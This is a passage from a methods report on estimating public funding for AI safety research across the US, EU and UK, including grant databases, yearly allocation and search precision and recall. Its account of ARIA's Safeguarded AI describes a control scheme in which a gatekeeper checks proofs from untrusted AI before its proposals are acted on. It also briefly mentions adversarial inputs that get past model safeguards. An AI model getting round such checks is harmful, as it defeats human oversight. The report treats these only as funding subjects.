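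The table puts these programmes side by side.

| Programme | Amount and period | Strict count | Middle count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million from 2023, about $10 million planned from 2024; three to four years | One or two first-round projects, about $1–2 million | Most or all | All |
| Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society | $20 million over five years from 2023 | Little or none | Individual projects | All |
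| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million; spread over the term in the award record | Only with evidence of a link to severe risks | All | All |
| Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace | Programme total not usable | Individual awards | Individual awards | Individual awards |
| Core computer science grants | Often about $600,000 over three years | A few awards | Work on robustness, control and interpretability | The same, plus fairness and privacy in AI |

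If 5% of the computer science directorate's $342 million for AI (the last row) were middle-count work, that would be $17 million a year, almost three times the yearly value of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The 5% is only an illustration, and the $342 million may already include Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so the two shouldn't be added together. Still, that programme may well be the smaller part of NSF's contribution.

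### Defence contracts

NSF estimates that it provides roughly 25% of federal support for AI research at US colleges and universities. The Department of Defense is one of the main sources of the rest.

Its research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019. GARD developed defences against inputs designed to fool machine learning systems, such as altered images that a model misidentifies. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded this kind of security work. GARD fits the middle count because the same kinds of weakness can let an attacker get past a model's safeguards, though DARPA funded it to make military systems more reliable. Of two later DARPA programmes that continue related work, SABER tests military AI by attacking it, and AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees about what a system can do.

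DARPA often pays for research through contracts, which buy a service or product for the government, rather than grants, which support work the recipient proposed for a public purpose. Contracts and grants go into different federal records, and many research databases take their data from funders' grant lists, which include titles, abstracts and named researchers. Contract records often have only a short description of the purchase. They usually name the main contractor, which may be a company, so a university subcontractor might not appear. Intel led one GARD team with Georgia Tech and described the value of the work only as "multimillion-dollar".

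The best source for a whole programme is DARPA's yearly budget justification to Congress, which lists planned spending by programme. If GARD or a successor has no figure for the year being counted, its cell should stay empty, like those for Japan and Korea.

Papers' acknowledgements show some of the funding that the databases miss. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of AI agents, acknowledges two DARPA contracts and a philanthropic programme at Schmidt Sciences. *SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark of models' safety in six scientific fields, had support from the Navy and Air Force research offices, DARPA, NASA, NSF and private foundations. That support included an NSF award for an AI institute on cyber defence and money from TIAMAT, a DARPA programme on transferring autonomous systems from simulation to the real world, neither of which would turn up in a search for AI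 safety programmes.

Public and private funding can be even harder to separate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is about training AI systems from human feedback. Its acknowledgements list the funders of three laboratories, including NSF, the Army, the Navy, DARPA, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. An NSF graduate fellowship supported one author. This is good evidence that public and private money pay for the same alignment research, but it can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

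### Terminated grants and changing budgets

In spring 2025, NSF halted grants that conflicted with President Trump's executive orders, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Grants for work on bias or disinformation, which mainly affect a broad count, were probably more exposed than grants for work on robustness. But technical projects might also have been at risk. The Nebraska and Augusta project, for instance, planned to prioritize students from underrepresented groups, according to its abstract, although its newer award suggests that the project survived.

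NSF's records list the amount it promised, so a total based on them can be wrong if a grant is terminated. NSF lists both the estimated total and the "funds obligated" for *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*, for example, as $600,000. Obligated funds are those NSF has legally committed, but the university receives them gradually as it spends on the project.

A hypothetical NSF award provides $1.2 million over four years from October 2023. NSF terminates it after 18 months, at the end of March 2025, when the university has spent $360,000. The award value is more than three times the money paid. Spreading the award evenly over four years gives $300,000 for calendar 2025, but stopping at the termination date reduces that to $75,000. With that cutoff, the total over the award's life is $450,000, which is still $90,000 too high because the project hired slowly. The amount paid is the best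 figure if the record has it. The record is also worth checking again later, since courts and appeals can restore a grant.

Fewer new grants also reduce future spending. NSF awarded 8,377 grants in fiscal 2025, down 21%, according to AIMBE (2026), an institute for medical and biological engineering. Many older awards were still running, so the full effect on research would take several years to appear.

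The president's budget requests are a poor guide to what NSF will have. For fiscal 2026 the president asked for $3.9 billion, $4.9 billion less than the year before, while asking Congress to keep AI funding level. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion, a cut of 3%, according to AAU, an association of research universities. For fiscal 2027 the president requested $4.0 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises a bill with $8.8 billion. Neither figure is an appropriation, but the Senate's is much closer to what Congress has recently provided. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, argues that the appropriations committees "never stopped defending" the agency even as it lost standing with the White House.

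Funding can also be cancelled after Congress approves it, so appropriations need checking against later records. In fiscal 2025, Congress designated $234 million for building research facilities as emergency funding, and the president cancelled it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. None of this money was for AI safety.

Funding for the relevant research can also fall while the total stays the same. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, finds that NSF's main research account was $7,176.5 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Within that account, NSF increased funding for its technology and innovation directorate by 46% and cut its six older research directorates by 16% overall. It cut each of the six, including computer science, by more than the 5% limit Congress had set. An estimate that assumed NSF's safety spending moved in line with its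 research account would not reflect these cuts.

NSF's programmes may also become less useful as categories. In September 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone 2026) announced that the agency was consolidating its funding opportunities. If narrow calls like Safe Learning-Enabled Systems become rarer, more of NSF's safety funding will be visible only in individual award records.

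## Counting EU and UK research programmes

In the EU and the UK, as in the US, individual awards are the best record of public research money. Much larger figures usually appear before the awards do, and most of them cover other subjects as well as safety.

### From work programme to project

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of about €95 billion. Most of the money for AI research reaches universities and companies in three steps:

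1. The European Commission publishes a work programme, usually for one or two years, that sets out what it wants to fund in a broad area such as digital technology and industry.
2. Within the work programme are calls for proposals, which contain topics. Each topic describes a research problem and has an indicative budget, the amount the Commission expects to spend on it.
3. Universities, companies and institutes apply in groups. A winning group signs a grant agreement, which fixes the most that the EU will pay for the project and how the partners will share it.

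The Commission doesn't promise money to anyone until it signs a grant agreement, and before then it can fund fewer projects than it planned or move money between topics. A topic can also cover several subjects. The budget for the 2021 topic "Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI" covers research on saving electricity as well as on robustness.

Suppose a topic has an indicative budget of €20 million, and the Commission funds three projects under it for a total of €18 million. Only one of them, worth €6 million over four years, works on robustness. A middle count should include €1.5 million a year for that project. Entering the topic's whole budget in the year of the call would make that year's figure about 13 times as high.

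Topics are still useful for finding projects. Besides the 2021 topic, two worth checking are "Explainable and Robust AI" from 2024 and a 2025 topic on assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Projects under the 2025 topic are the most likely to fit a strict count, because AI safety institutes do similar work. But the 2025 and 2026 calls add little or nothing to a table for 2025. The Commission aims to sign grants within eight months of a deadline, so projects from a call that closed in autumn 2025 start around mid-2026, and many from the 2026 calls won't start until 2027.

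The EU also funds Networks of Excellence, which link research groups in several countries. Computer Vision Center's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025) puts their number at nine, with subjects that include machine learning, cybersecurity and privacy. Counting the funding for all nine would overstate spending on AI safety. Even ENFIELD, whose full name includes "trustworthy", also works on AI that uses less energy. TAILOR, an earlier network on trustworthy AI, began in 2020 under the previous research programme, so a search limited to Horizon Europe would miss its spending from 2021 onwards.

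### Working out one project's yearly funding

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is the network whose name is closest to AI safety. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, coordinates it. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the coordinator, 18 participants and seven partners, or 26 organisations.

For each organisation, CORDIS lists the net EU contribution, which is what the organisation keeps after passing on any share to an affiliated body. Adding these amounts gives the EU's funding for the project without counting the affiliates twice. CORDIS also lists total costs, but these can include spending that the EU doesn't cover.

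Published totals for ELSA differ. PAL Robotics, a robot maker in the network, gives ELSA's funding as 7.4 million, presumably in euros. ELLIS, the wider network of AI researchers on which ELSA builds, gives a higher figure in the title of *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center*.

The gap may come from the seven partners in the UK and Switzerland, which take part without signing the grant agreement. University of Birmingham's *ELSA* lists UKRI's Horizon Europe underwriting as the source of its funding. This scheme paid for UK researchers' work in EU projects before the UK joined Horizon Europe in 2024. If the UK and Switzerland paid for all seven partners, both totals could be right, with the EU providing €7.4 million of the €10 million. The British part would then count as UKRI funding, and a compiler who used the €10 million total should not add it again.

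The yearly figure also depends on the project's dates. The University of Oxford's *ELSA* lists the project's end date as August 2025, three years after it began, but the Commission later extended the project by a year. The table shows how the choice of amount and dates affects the yearly figure, assuming the extension brought no new money and spending was even over time.

| Assumption | 2025 | 2026 |
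|---|---|---|
| €7.4 million over the original three years | €1.6 million | €0 |
| €7.4 million over four years | €1.9 million | €1.2 million |
| €10 million over four years | €2.5 million | €1.7 million |

The middle row is the best estimate of the EU's own money. A compiler using the original dates would record nothing for 2026, although the network ran for eight months of that year.

ELSA has research programmes on technical robustness and safety, on privacy, and on human agency and oversight. Its planned results include guarantees and certificates of robustness. Its six areas of application range from health to self-driving cars. PAL Robotics, for instance, uses one of its robots to test how machines can work safely with people.

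A broad count would include all of ELSA. A middle count would include the robustness programme and perhaps the oversight programme. If each programme received a third of the money, the middle count would be €0.6 million a year with robustness alone, or €1.2 million with both. The project's stated objective does not mention severe risks from advanced AI, so a strict count needs evidence from particular pieces of work. That evidence might be in the network's progress reports, the first of which, CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, covers September 2022 to February 2024.

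CORDIS sorts projects into scientific fields by a partly automatic process, which put ELSA under governance, ethical principles, robotics and computer security. A search filtered for machine learning could miss it, so it is safer to search the text of project objectives as well.

### European Research Council grants

The European Research Council (ERC) also spends Horizon Europe money, but researchers choose the topics for its main grants, and the council judges proposals on scientific quality alone. Applicants don't have to describe their work as safe or trustworthy to win a grant, and these grants have no topic budget that someone compiling a total could start from.

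Most ERC grants fund one lead researcher for up to five years, with standard limits of €1.5 million, €2 million or €2.5 million depending on career stage. At those limits, a five-year grant is worth €300,000 to €500,000 a year, so a handful of relevant grants could match the EU's yearly spending on ELSA.

Relevant grants can be hard to identify by title. Marta Kwiatkowska's ERC project at Oxford, FUN2MODEL, develops ways to guarantee the behaviour of systems that contain neural networks, so it fits the middle count. Its full title mentions probabilistic reasoning and deep learning but not safety.

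The opposite mistake is to count a researcher's grants because the researcher belongs to a safety network. ELSA's objective in CORDIS mentions 113 ERC grants among ELLIS's fellows and scholars. At €1.5 million each, those would total about €170 million, 23 times the EU's funding for ELSA. But ELLIS covers machine learning in general, and most of those grants probably have little to do with safety.

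### UKRI's responsible AI programmes

DSIT's research plans allocate £8.8 billion to UKRI for 2025/26, over 130 times the AI Security Institute's budget. As with NSF, the total does not show how much goes to safety. Three programmes are the obvious places to start looking for safety funding.

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme began in 2020 with £33 million. It paid for a central hub and for research groups on functionality, resilience, security, verifiability, trust, and governance and regulation. Many of the systems were robots, drones or vehicles. The work on resilience and verifiability could be included in a middle count, while studies of how far people trust machines belong in a broad one. Most of the programme had ended by 2025, so it should add little or nothing to that year's total.

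Responsible AI UK followed in 2023 with £31 million. Its largest projects cover AI in policing and criminal justice, the limitations of language models in medicine and law, and ways for people without technical training to audit AI systems. The research on language models might fit a middle count. The rest mostly concerns fairness, accountability and present-day harm, which only a broad count includes.

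The third programme is the £117 million doctoral training scheme from 2022, which was only partly for responsible AI. UKRI chose 12 centres in 2023, averaging just under £10 million each. York's centre trains students in the safety of AI systems, and Edinburgh's covers responsible and trustworthy language processing. Several others focus on applying AI in fields such as medicine and environmental science.

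Two average centres would cost about £20 million. If the money lasts eight years, long enough for five yearly intakes on four-year degrees, that is £2.4 million a year. Some students at the other centres will also work on safety, but finding them requires checking individual theses.

The three headline amounts add up to £181 million, nearly three times the AI Security Institute's planned budget for 2025/26. A realistic broad count for 2025 is much lower, at about £9 million or £10 million. Responsible AI UK provides about £6 million to £8 million of that if its funding lasts four or five years, and the York and Edinburgh centres provide the rest. Very little of this would fit a strict count.

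### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is separate from UKRI and lets its programme directors choose ambitious goals and change course quickly. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, is closer to what philanthropic donors mean by AI safety.

The original idea was to get useful work from powerful AI without having to trust it. An AI system that proposed a way to run an electricity grid, for example, would also have to supply a mathematical proof that the proposal met a safety requirement. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof before anyone acted on the proposal.

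This requires a mathematical model of the grid and its surroundings, a precise statement of what is acceptable, and a proof that a trusted program can check. The statement could set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, its current director, Ammann, describes the original hope that successful demonstrations would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

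Much of the early work in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is mathematics. The programme lists 22 theory projects, including "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" and "Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets". A search for "AI safety" would miss both titles, but a strict count would include them because of the programme's aim.

The programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to run from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, which averages £17 million a year. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) mentions the £59 million while announcing nine new projects, two of them led by Oxford researchers, but that figure covers the whole programme. Individual awards are far smaller. The university reports awards of £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000 for three earlier theory projects.

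### What ARIA has spent and promised

Unlike DSIT's accounts for the AI Security Institute, ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) has a spending line suitable for a safety total. ARIA spent £14.6 million on "Mathematics for Safe AI" in 2025–26, up from £2.3 million the year before. This research area included the Safeguarded AI programme and small grants outside it, most of which are also relevant to safety.

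Adding a quarter of the first year's spending to three quarters of the second's gives about £11.5 million for calendar 2025. That is about $15.5 million at the exchange rate used earlier for the AI Security Institute, or more than twice the yearly value of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The true figure may be a little lower, because spending was rising quickly and more than a quarter of the second year's spending probably fell in early 2026.

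The line leaves out ARIA's staff and running costs, whereas the AI Security Institute's budget includes its own. Adding a proportional share of ARIA's costs would raise the 2025–26 figure from £14.6 million to about £17 million. Philanthropic totals don't usually include the donor's own costs, so the lower figure is better for comparing grants.

In the two years to March 2026, ARIA spent £16.9 million on the research area, or 29% of the programme's £59 million budget. To use the rest by the end of 2027, it would have to spend at least £24 million a year. That is possible, but it would be unwise to count the full budget as money that researchers will certainly receive.

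The accounts give future commitments only for ARIA as a whole. In March 2026 it had funding agreements worth £514 million, of which £370 million was still to be spent, and it can end them with 60 days' notice. Anyone compiling a total has to go through ARIA's quarterly lists of contracts and grants over £25,000 to find what it has promised to Safeguarded AI.

ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists nine awards to the programme from July to September 2025, totalling £14.8 million. That total is almost the same as the research area's spending for the whole year, but this is a coincidence. The awards last up to three and a half years, and the accounts record the money as recipients do the work. Adding the two figures would count some of the money twice. The quarter is also not typical, since ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March lists only one new award to the programme,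 worth £186,017.

University College London is the only university among the nine recipients, and it receives 5% of the money. Most of the rest goes to software companies and independent research organisations, so a database of university grants would omit nearly all of it. The same list has ten smaller awards under Mathematics for Safe AI, worth £2.9 million. One of them gives almost £500,000 to Redwood Research, a non-profit that private AI safety donors also fund.

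Contract extensions are harder to trace because ARIA lists them without naming the programme. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for April to June lists a £1.7 million extension that raises a contract with Ink & Switch, a research company, to £4.9 million. This implies an original value of £3.2 million, which matches the company's Safeguarded AI contract from 2025, so the £4.9 million should replace the earlier figure rather than be added to it.

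The software company HASH appears to have two separate contracts. Its Safeguarded AI contract from July 2025 was worth £3.0 million. An extension of £5.7 million raised the other to £6.5 million, which implies an original value of about £0.8 million. Counting only the £6.5 million contract would leave £3.0 million out of the total.

The table compares the main EU and UK amounts for calendar 2025.

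| Funding | Estimate for 2025 | Strict count | Middle count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA, EU money only | €1.9 million | Only with evidence of a link to severe risks | €0.6–1.2 million | All |
| Responsible AI UK | £6–8 million | Little or none | Individual projects | All |
| York and Edinburgh doctoral centres | £2.4 million | Individual students | Part | All |
| ARIA, Mathematics for Safe AI | £11.5 million | Nearly all | All | All |

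ARIA's funding therefore matters most in a strict count, which excludes almost all the funding from UKRI's programmes. In a broad count, ARIA's funding and UKRI's programme funding are similar in size, at least before adding UKRI's ordinary research grants.

### How Safeguarded AI changed

ARIA originally planned to give £18 million, or 31% of the programme's £59 million budget, to a non-profit that would develop AI systems able to use the programme's mathematical tools, but it cancelled the plan in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the director at the time, explained that AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million to expanding the tools. A table based on the original call would therefore include an award that ARIA never made, and adding the £18 million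 to the £59 million would count it twice.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. Existing projects continued. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that comes with a proof of its security.

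It is debatable whether this still belongs in a strict count. Dalrymple argues that AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks possible for more people, so securing power grids and water systems is part of protecting the public from AI. But the same reasoning would also cover much of ordinary cybersecurity, including the government's pilots for finding vulnerabilities in its own systems. It seems more consistent to keep the tools in the strict count, since they should help people check what AI systems produce, and to put the new security applications in the middle count at most.

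This makes little difference to 2025, when most of the spending came from the original plan, but it could matter more from 2026/27. ARIA expected to offer £10 million in a joint call for Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, a programme on how AI agents can deal with one another securely. The call is now open, but ARIA has not said how it will divide the money, and *Safeguarded AI* says ARIA may make no awards in some rounds. A total should therefore exclude the £10 million until the awards are announced.

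Future accounts may also be harder to compare. ARIA has moved Safeguarded AI from Mathematics for Safe AI to another research area, Trust Everything, Everywhere, which spent £0.3 million in 2025–26. If the accounts reflect the move, reported spending on Mathematics for Safe AI could fall sharply even if Safeguarded AI's funding is not cut. The figure for Trust Everything, Everywhere would also include Scaling Trust, so anyone compiling a total would need the contract lists to separate the two.

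## Finding university grants in Dimensions and other databases

Many relevant grants come from schemes open to any topic, such as NSF's core awards and the ERC's main grants. The only practical way to find them is to search grant records. The largest collection is Dimensions, a commercial database that the London company Digital Science sells to universities, funders and governments. It also covers publications, patents and clinical trials, and links grants to the papers that acknowledge them.

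### What Dimensions contains and what it costs

Dimensions gets its grant records from funders or from public sources. It has more than 8 million grants, worth around $2.6 trillion, from about 700 funders. It leaves out funders that don't publish their grants, don't let companies reuse the data, or publish it in a format that software can't read.

Most records include a title, abstract, funder, recipient organisation, researchers, start and end dates, and an amount. Dimensions adds research fields, which it assigns by machine learning. The other details depend on what the funder releases. The European Commission, for example, doesn't release researchers' names, according to Dimensions, so a search for known safety researchers could miss their EU grants. *Grants*, Dimensions' technical guide to the records, warns that the names of funding schemes are not standardised, which makes them unreliable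 for adding up a programme's awards.

Many records also lack an amount. Dimensions (2024) reported 7.1 million grants totaling $2.6 trillion, with an average of $481,000. Dividing the total by the average gives about 5.4 million grants, so roughly a quarter of the records probably had no amount.

The free version of Dimensions doesn't include grants, and the paid version is expensive. The *Statement of Requirement (SoR)* (2022) from Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, puts the price of one year's access for all its staff at £203,500. The UK's Government Office for Science had a much cheaper contract, worth £99,320 for up to two years, which included an API, an interface that lets software run the searches (Contracts Finder, 2021).

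Digital Science's Scientometric Researcher Access to Data (SRAD) program offers free data for non-commercial projects that study research itself, and a count of public AI safety grants might qualify. University staff may already have access through their library. In the UK, Jisc, which buys digital services for universities, can offer subscriptions to its members under an agreement listed on Find a Tender as worth about £400,000.

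### How CSET used Dimensions

In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used Dimensions to study US government grants that started between January 2017 and May 2023. Their dataset has 235,692 competitive grants, meaning grants for specific research projects, from 45 federal agencies.

Dimensions listed 64 federal funders, but some were parts of the same agency, including seven NSF directorates, so these were merged with the help of experts. The merged list still separates the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities from its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An error like this slightly changes each funder's share but not the overall total.

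Schoeberl and Dohmen identified AI grants using a research field that Dimensions had already assigned, "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". The field contained 19,459 grants, or about 3,200 a year. AI's share stayed at 8% to 9% of all grants and about 8% of the money, with no upward trend through 2022. NSF awarded 8,800 of the AI grants, the Navy 2,300 and NIH 2,000. Companies received 23% of AI grants but only 6% of grants in other fields, so a search limited to universities would miss much publicly funded AI research.

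Schoeberl and Dohmen warn that agencies differ greatly in how they report grants. If one agency reports all its awards and another only some, the difference in reporting can look like a difference in priorities. They also read a random sample of 200 records and found that the funders, recipients, amounts and fields were mostly right. That is reassuring for a study of AI as a whole, but a sample of 200 grants drawn from all disciplines would contain very few about AI safety, if any. They don't divide AI into topics, and they name this as a subject for further research.

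### The free alternatives

For the main funders in the US, EU and UK, free databases contain most of what a compiler needs.

| Database | What it covers | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | About 700 funders worldwide | One search across countries, with links to papers | Cost; missing funders and amounts |
| NSF Award Search | NSF | Abstracts and award amounts from the funder itself | One funder |
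| CORDIS | EU research programmes | The EU's contribution to each organisation | Incomplete on money from outside the EU programme |
| Gateway to Research | UKRI | Abstracts and amounts from all the UK research councils | Studentships usually have no amount of their own; ARIA is outside UKRI |
| USAspending | US federal grants and contracts | Individual payments and changes to awards | Uneven descriptions; some agencies don't report |

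The gaps in USAspending can be large. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites a government audit that found 49 agencies had not reported their data. Those agencies accounted for over $5 billion of spending in fiscal 2022.

Dimensions is most useful for finding grants from smaller funders and from countries that have no good public database. A grant's amount and dates are safer to take from the funder's own record, which is likely to be more recent.

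### The AI Index's count of contracts and grants

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts public spending on AI from official records instead of Dimensions. It takes data on US grants from USAspending and data on US contracts mainly from the federal procurement database. For Europe, it uses public contract notices, which it translates into English.

The AI Index team began with a list of AI terms, some of them from the OECD's *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects*, which had developed a vocabulary for searching 13 funding databases. The team used software to suggest terms with similar meanings and reviewed the suggestions by hand. The OECD study found that AI research funding grew from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019, according to ITIF (2021), a US think tank.

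They then searched for awards containing those terms and used two language-processing models to estimate how likely each match was to be about AI. They read every match that scored below 20% and checked all high-value tenders, because a mistake in one could shift the total.

The US total for 2013 to 2024 is about $20.4 billion. Grants account for $15.9 billion of this, contracts for $3.9 billion, and more flexible agreements called "other transactions" for about $650 million. The European total is $3.7 billion, including $1.6 billion from the UK.

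The European total leaves out grants, such as Horizon Europe and UKRI research grants, so it isn't directly comparable to the US total, which is more than five times as large. Without grants, the US total is about $4.5 billion, much closer to Europe's. Some of the European total also consists of maximum contract values, so actual spending may be lower.

The AI Index total is also a poor starting point for estimating safety spending. It includes $1.9 billion from NSF, about 38% of the $5.05 billion in US AI grants for 2024. That is three times the $636 million in NSF's AI plan for fiscal 2024. The AI Index probably includes many projects that use AI but NSF would count under another subject, and it may also include money for later years. Applying a safety percentage from one of these totals to the other could give an answer that is off by a factor of three.

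Agencies increasingly add AI work to awards they made years earlier, so counting an award's full value would put AI spending in years before the AI work began. The AI Index now counts only transactions after AI first appears in the record. A compiler of AI safety totals would do well to use the same rule, for example for a robotics grant from 2020 that added work on language model safety in 2025. This requires the transaction records in USAspending, because Dimensions usually has only the award's total.

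### Choosing and testing search terms

Precision is the share of the grant money in a search's results that is relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant grant money that the search finds. Starting with high recall is best because a reader can remove irrelevant grants from the results but can't add grants the search missed.

*Trust Issues*, a study of NSF by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), searched NSF Award Search for computer science grants from fiscal 2018 to 2022, using general terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "AI". The search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of which were not about AI. The researchers drew a random 100 from each year, read all 500 titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants by research direction.

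They estimated that 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI money went to grants whose main aim was trustworthy AI. Robustness and safety received about 6%, while interpretability and fairness each received about 2%. Privacy's share grew from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. Counting grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raised the five-year share to 18%.

These shares can replace the illustrative 5% used earlier for core NSF grants. Robustness and interpretability, which fit the middle count, add up to 8%, or about $27 million of the computer science directorate's $342 million for AI in fiscal 2024. All four topics, which are closer to a broad count, come to between $34 million and $51 million. Both estimates are rough and assume that the shares had not changed since 2022. In a sample of 100 grants, a topic with 2% of the money might have one or two projects, so the apparent growth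 in privacy research could come from a handful of awards.

Narrower search terms save reading but miss more. The table compares three obvious choices.

| Search term | What it finds | Likely false matches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" | Projects that use the field's own name | AI safety systems for roads, factories or building sites | Interpretability, robustness and formal verification |
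| "alignment" | Work on making AI pursue the intended aims | DNA sequence alignment, telescope alignment, school curricula, "in alignment with" | Work on testing and controlling AI |
| "trustworthy AI" | Robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy | Weather or medical projects that use the phrase as a label | Mathematical theory and work that describes a specific problem |

Searching for all three phrases can still miss a relevant grant. One project in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is titled "Verifying and Enforcing Safety Constraints in AI-based Sequential Generation". NSF's description mentions assessing "the safety of AI programs", aligning AI systems with human values and building public trust. The description plainly covers all three subjects but contains none of the three phrases. A search for "alignment" would find it only if the database also searched for related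 forms such as "align".

Searching for abbreviations can return irrelevant grants outside computer science. In health research, "AI" can mean American Indian, avian influenza or aromatase inhibitor (a cancer drug), and "ML" can match millilitres. Both abbreviations were usable in the FAS search because it covered only one NSF directorate. A search of all funders should spell out "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning".

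A better query requires each result to contain both an AI term, such as "machine learning", "neural network" or "language model", and a term for a safety problem, such as "robustness", "interpretability", "jailbreak", "oversight" or "formal verification". According to its *Quick Start Guide*, Dimensions can search either the full data or only titles and abstracts. Searching only titles and abstracts is usually better here, because a full search can match text that the user can't see, which makes false matches hard to explain.

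The next step is to test the query on grants already known to be relevant. These should come from outside the search, for example from programme award lists or AI safety papers. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) uses Dimensions to trace grants to the papers they funded, and a compiler can follow the same links backwards, from papers to grants. An acknowledgement alone doesn't show that a grant is relevant, so someone still has to read each grant's abstract.

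Suppose the test list contains the 11 first-round projects in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, worth $10.9 million, and the $9 million National Deep Inference Fabric. A search for "safety" finds the 11 projects but misses the Fabric. Its recall is 92% by number of grants but only 55% by money, which is the measure that matters for a funding total. Adding "interpretability" to the query would probably find the missing grant.

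Even a good test list tends to make recall look too high, because well-known grants are usually the easiest to find. A list that includes obscure projects, such as ARIA's mathematical ones, gives a more accurate result. The wording of grants also changes over time. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) examines 221,425 abstracts from NSF, NIH and UKRI for phrases that language models tend to overuse. If more applicants write proposals with AI, a query that worked well on grants from 2020 may work less well on those from 2026, so the test list should include recent awards.

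### Turning records into yearly amounts

A compiler has to remove duplicates before adding up the results. Records with the same funder and grant number are usually copies. Records with the same title but different numbers need checking, like the NSF awards described earlier. Their recipients, dates and amounts normally show whether they represent separate funding.

The next step is to spread multi-year awards over their terms. Dimensions' figures for funding by year can be misleading because they count each grant's full amount in every year that the grant is active. The table shows the effect for an invented $3 million grant that runs from October 2023 to September 2026.

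| Method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount in every active year | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $12 million |
| Spread evenly by month | $0.25 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0.75 million | $3 million |

Dimensions has a separate function, "funding_per_year", that avoids the problem. Dimensions' headline figures can also mislead. The $594.2 billion it reported in 2024 as the "total funding of projects active in 2024" seems to be the full value of those projects, much of which belongs to other years. Schoeberl and Dohmen assigned each grant to the year it started, which works for tracking new awards but not for estimating how much research is under way.

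A compiler should spread a grant across its years before converting the currency. Dimensions' *How is the funding amount awarded calculated across multiple currencies?* explains that the database normally uses the exchange rate on the day a grant starts. Suppose a UK grant provides £300,000 a year and started when the pound was worth $1.20. Dimensions would value each year's share at $360,000. If the pound averaged $1.35 in 2025, that year's share was worth $405,000. To avoid this error, a compiler can download the amount in the original currency, spread it, and convert each year's share at that year's average rate. Comparing years also requires adjusting for inflation, as Schoeberl and Dohmen did by converting everything to 2023 dollars.

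Some grants are listed without an amount, and these shouldn't be counted as zero. The funder's website may have the missing figure. If not, the mean for grants of the same length from the same funder and scheme is a reasonable substitute. The mean is better than the median here because a few large grants often provide much of the money. In the AI Index's data, US AI grants have a median of $304,000 and a mean of $710,000, so 100 missing amounts would add about $30 million using the median and $71 million using the mean. The comparison grants have to be similar, because the mean for all AI grants would be far too high for a set of doctoral studentships.

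### Correcting for false matches and missed grants

No search returns all the relevant grants and nothing else, but a compiler can correct for both kinds of error:

estimated total = money retrieved × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a search retrieves $400 million in grants, and a sample shows that 15% of that money, or $60 million, is relevant. If tests on known grants show that the search finds only 60% of relevant money, dividing $60 million by 0.6 gives a total of $100 million.

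Both percentages have to be measured in money. If 15% of the grants are relevant but those grants are smaller than average, less than 15% of the money is relevant. The $400 million must also match the period of the total, so for a 2025 total it should be the money assigned to 2025, not the full value of every award active that year.

The result is quite sensitive to errors in the percentages, as the table shows for the same $400 million.

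| Precision | 50% recall | 60% recall | 75% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 million | $67 million | $53 million |
| 15% | $120 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| 20% | $160 million | $133 million | $107 million |

The highest figure is three times the lowest, although none of the percentages is very far from the original estimate. It makes sense to publish the range as well as the central figure. Improving the query also helps, because a search with 90% recall needs a much smaller correction than one with 60%.

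The formula adds an estimate for grants that nobody has identified, so it can't show who funded them. If the search works better for NSF than for the EU, applying one recall figure to both will make NSF's share look too large. Each major funder with enough known grants needs its own recall test. For a small funder, it is easier to read the whole list of grants.

### Large grants and small samples

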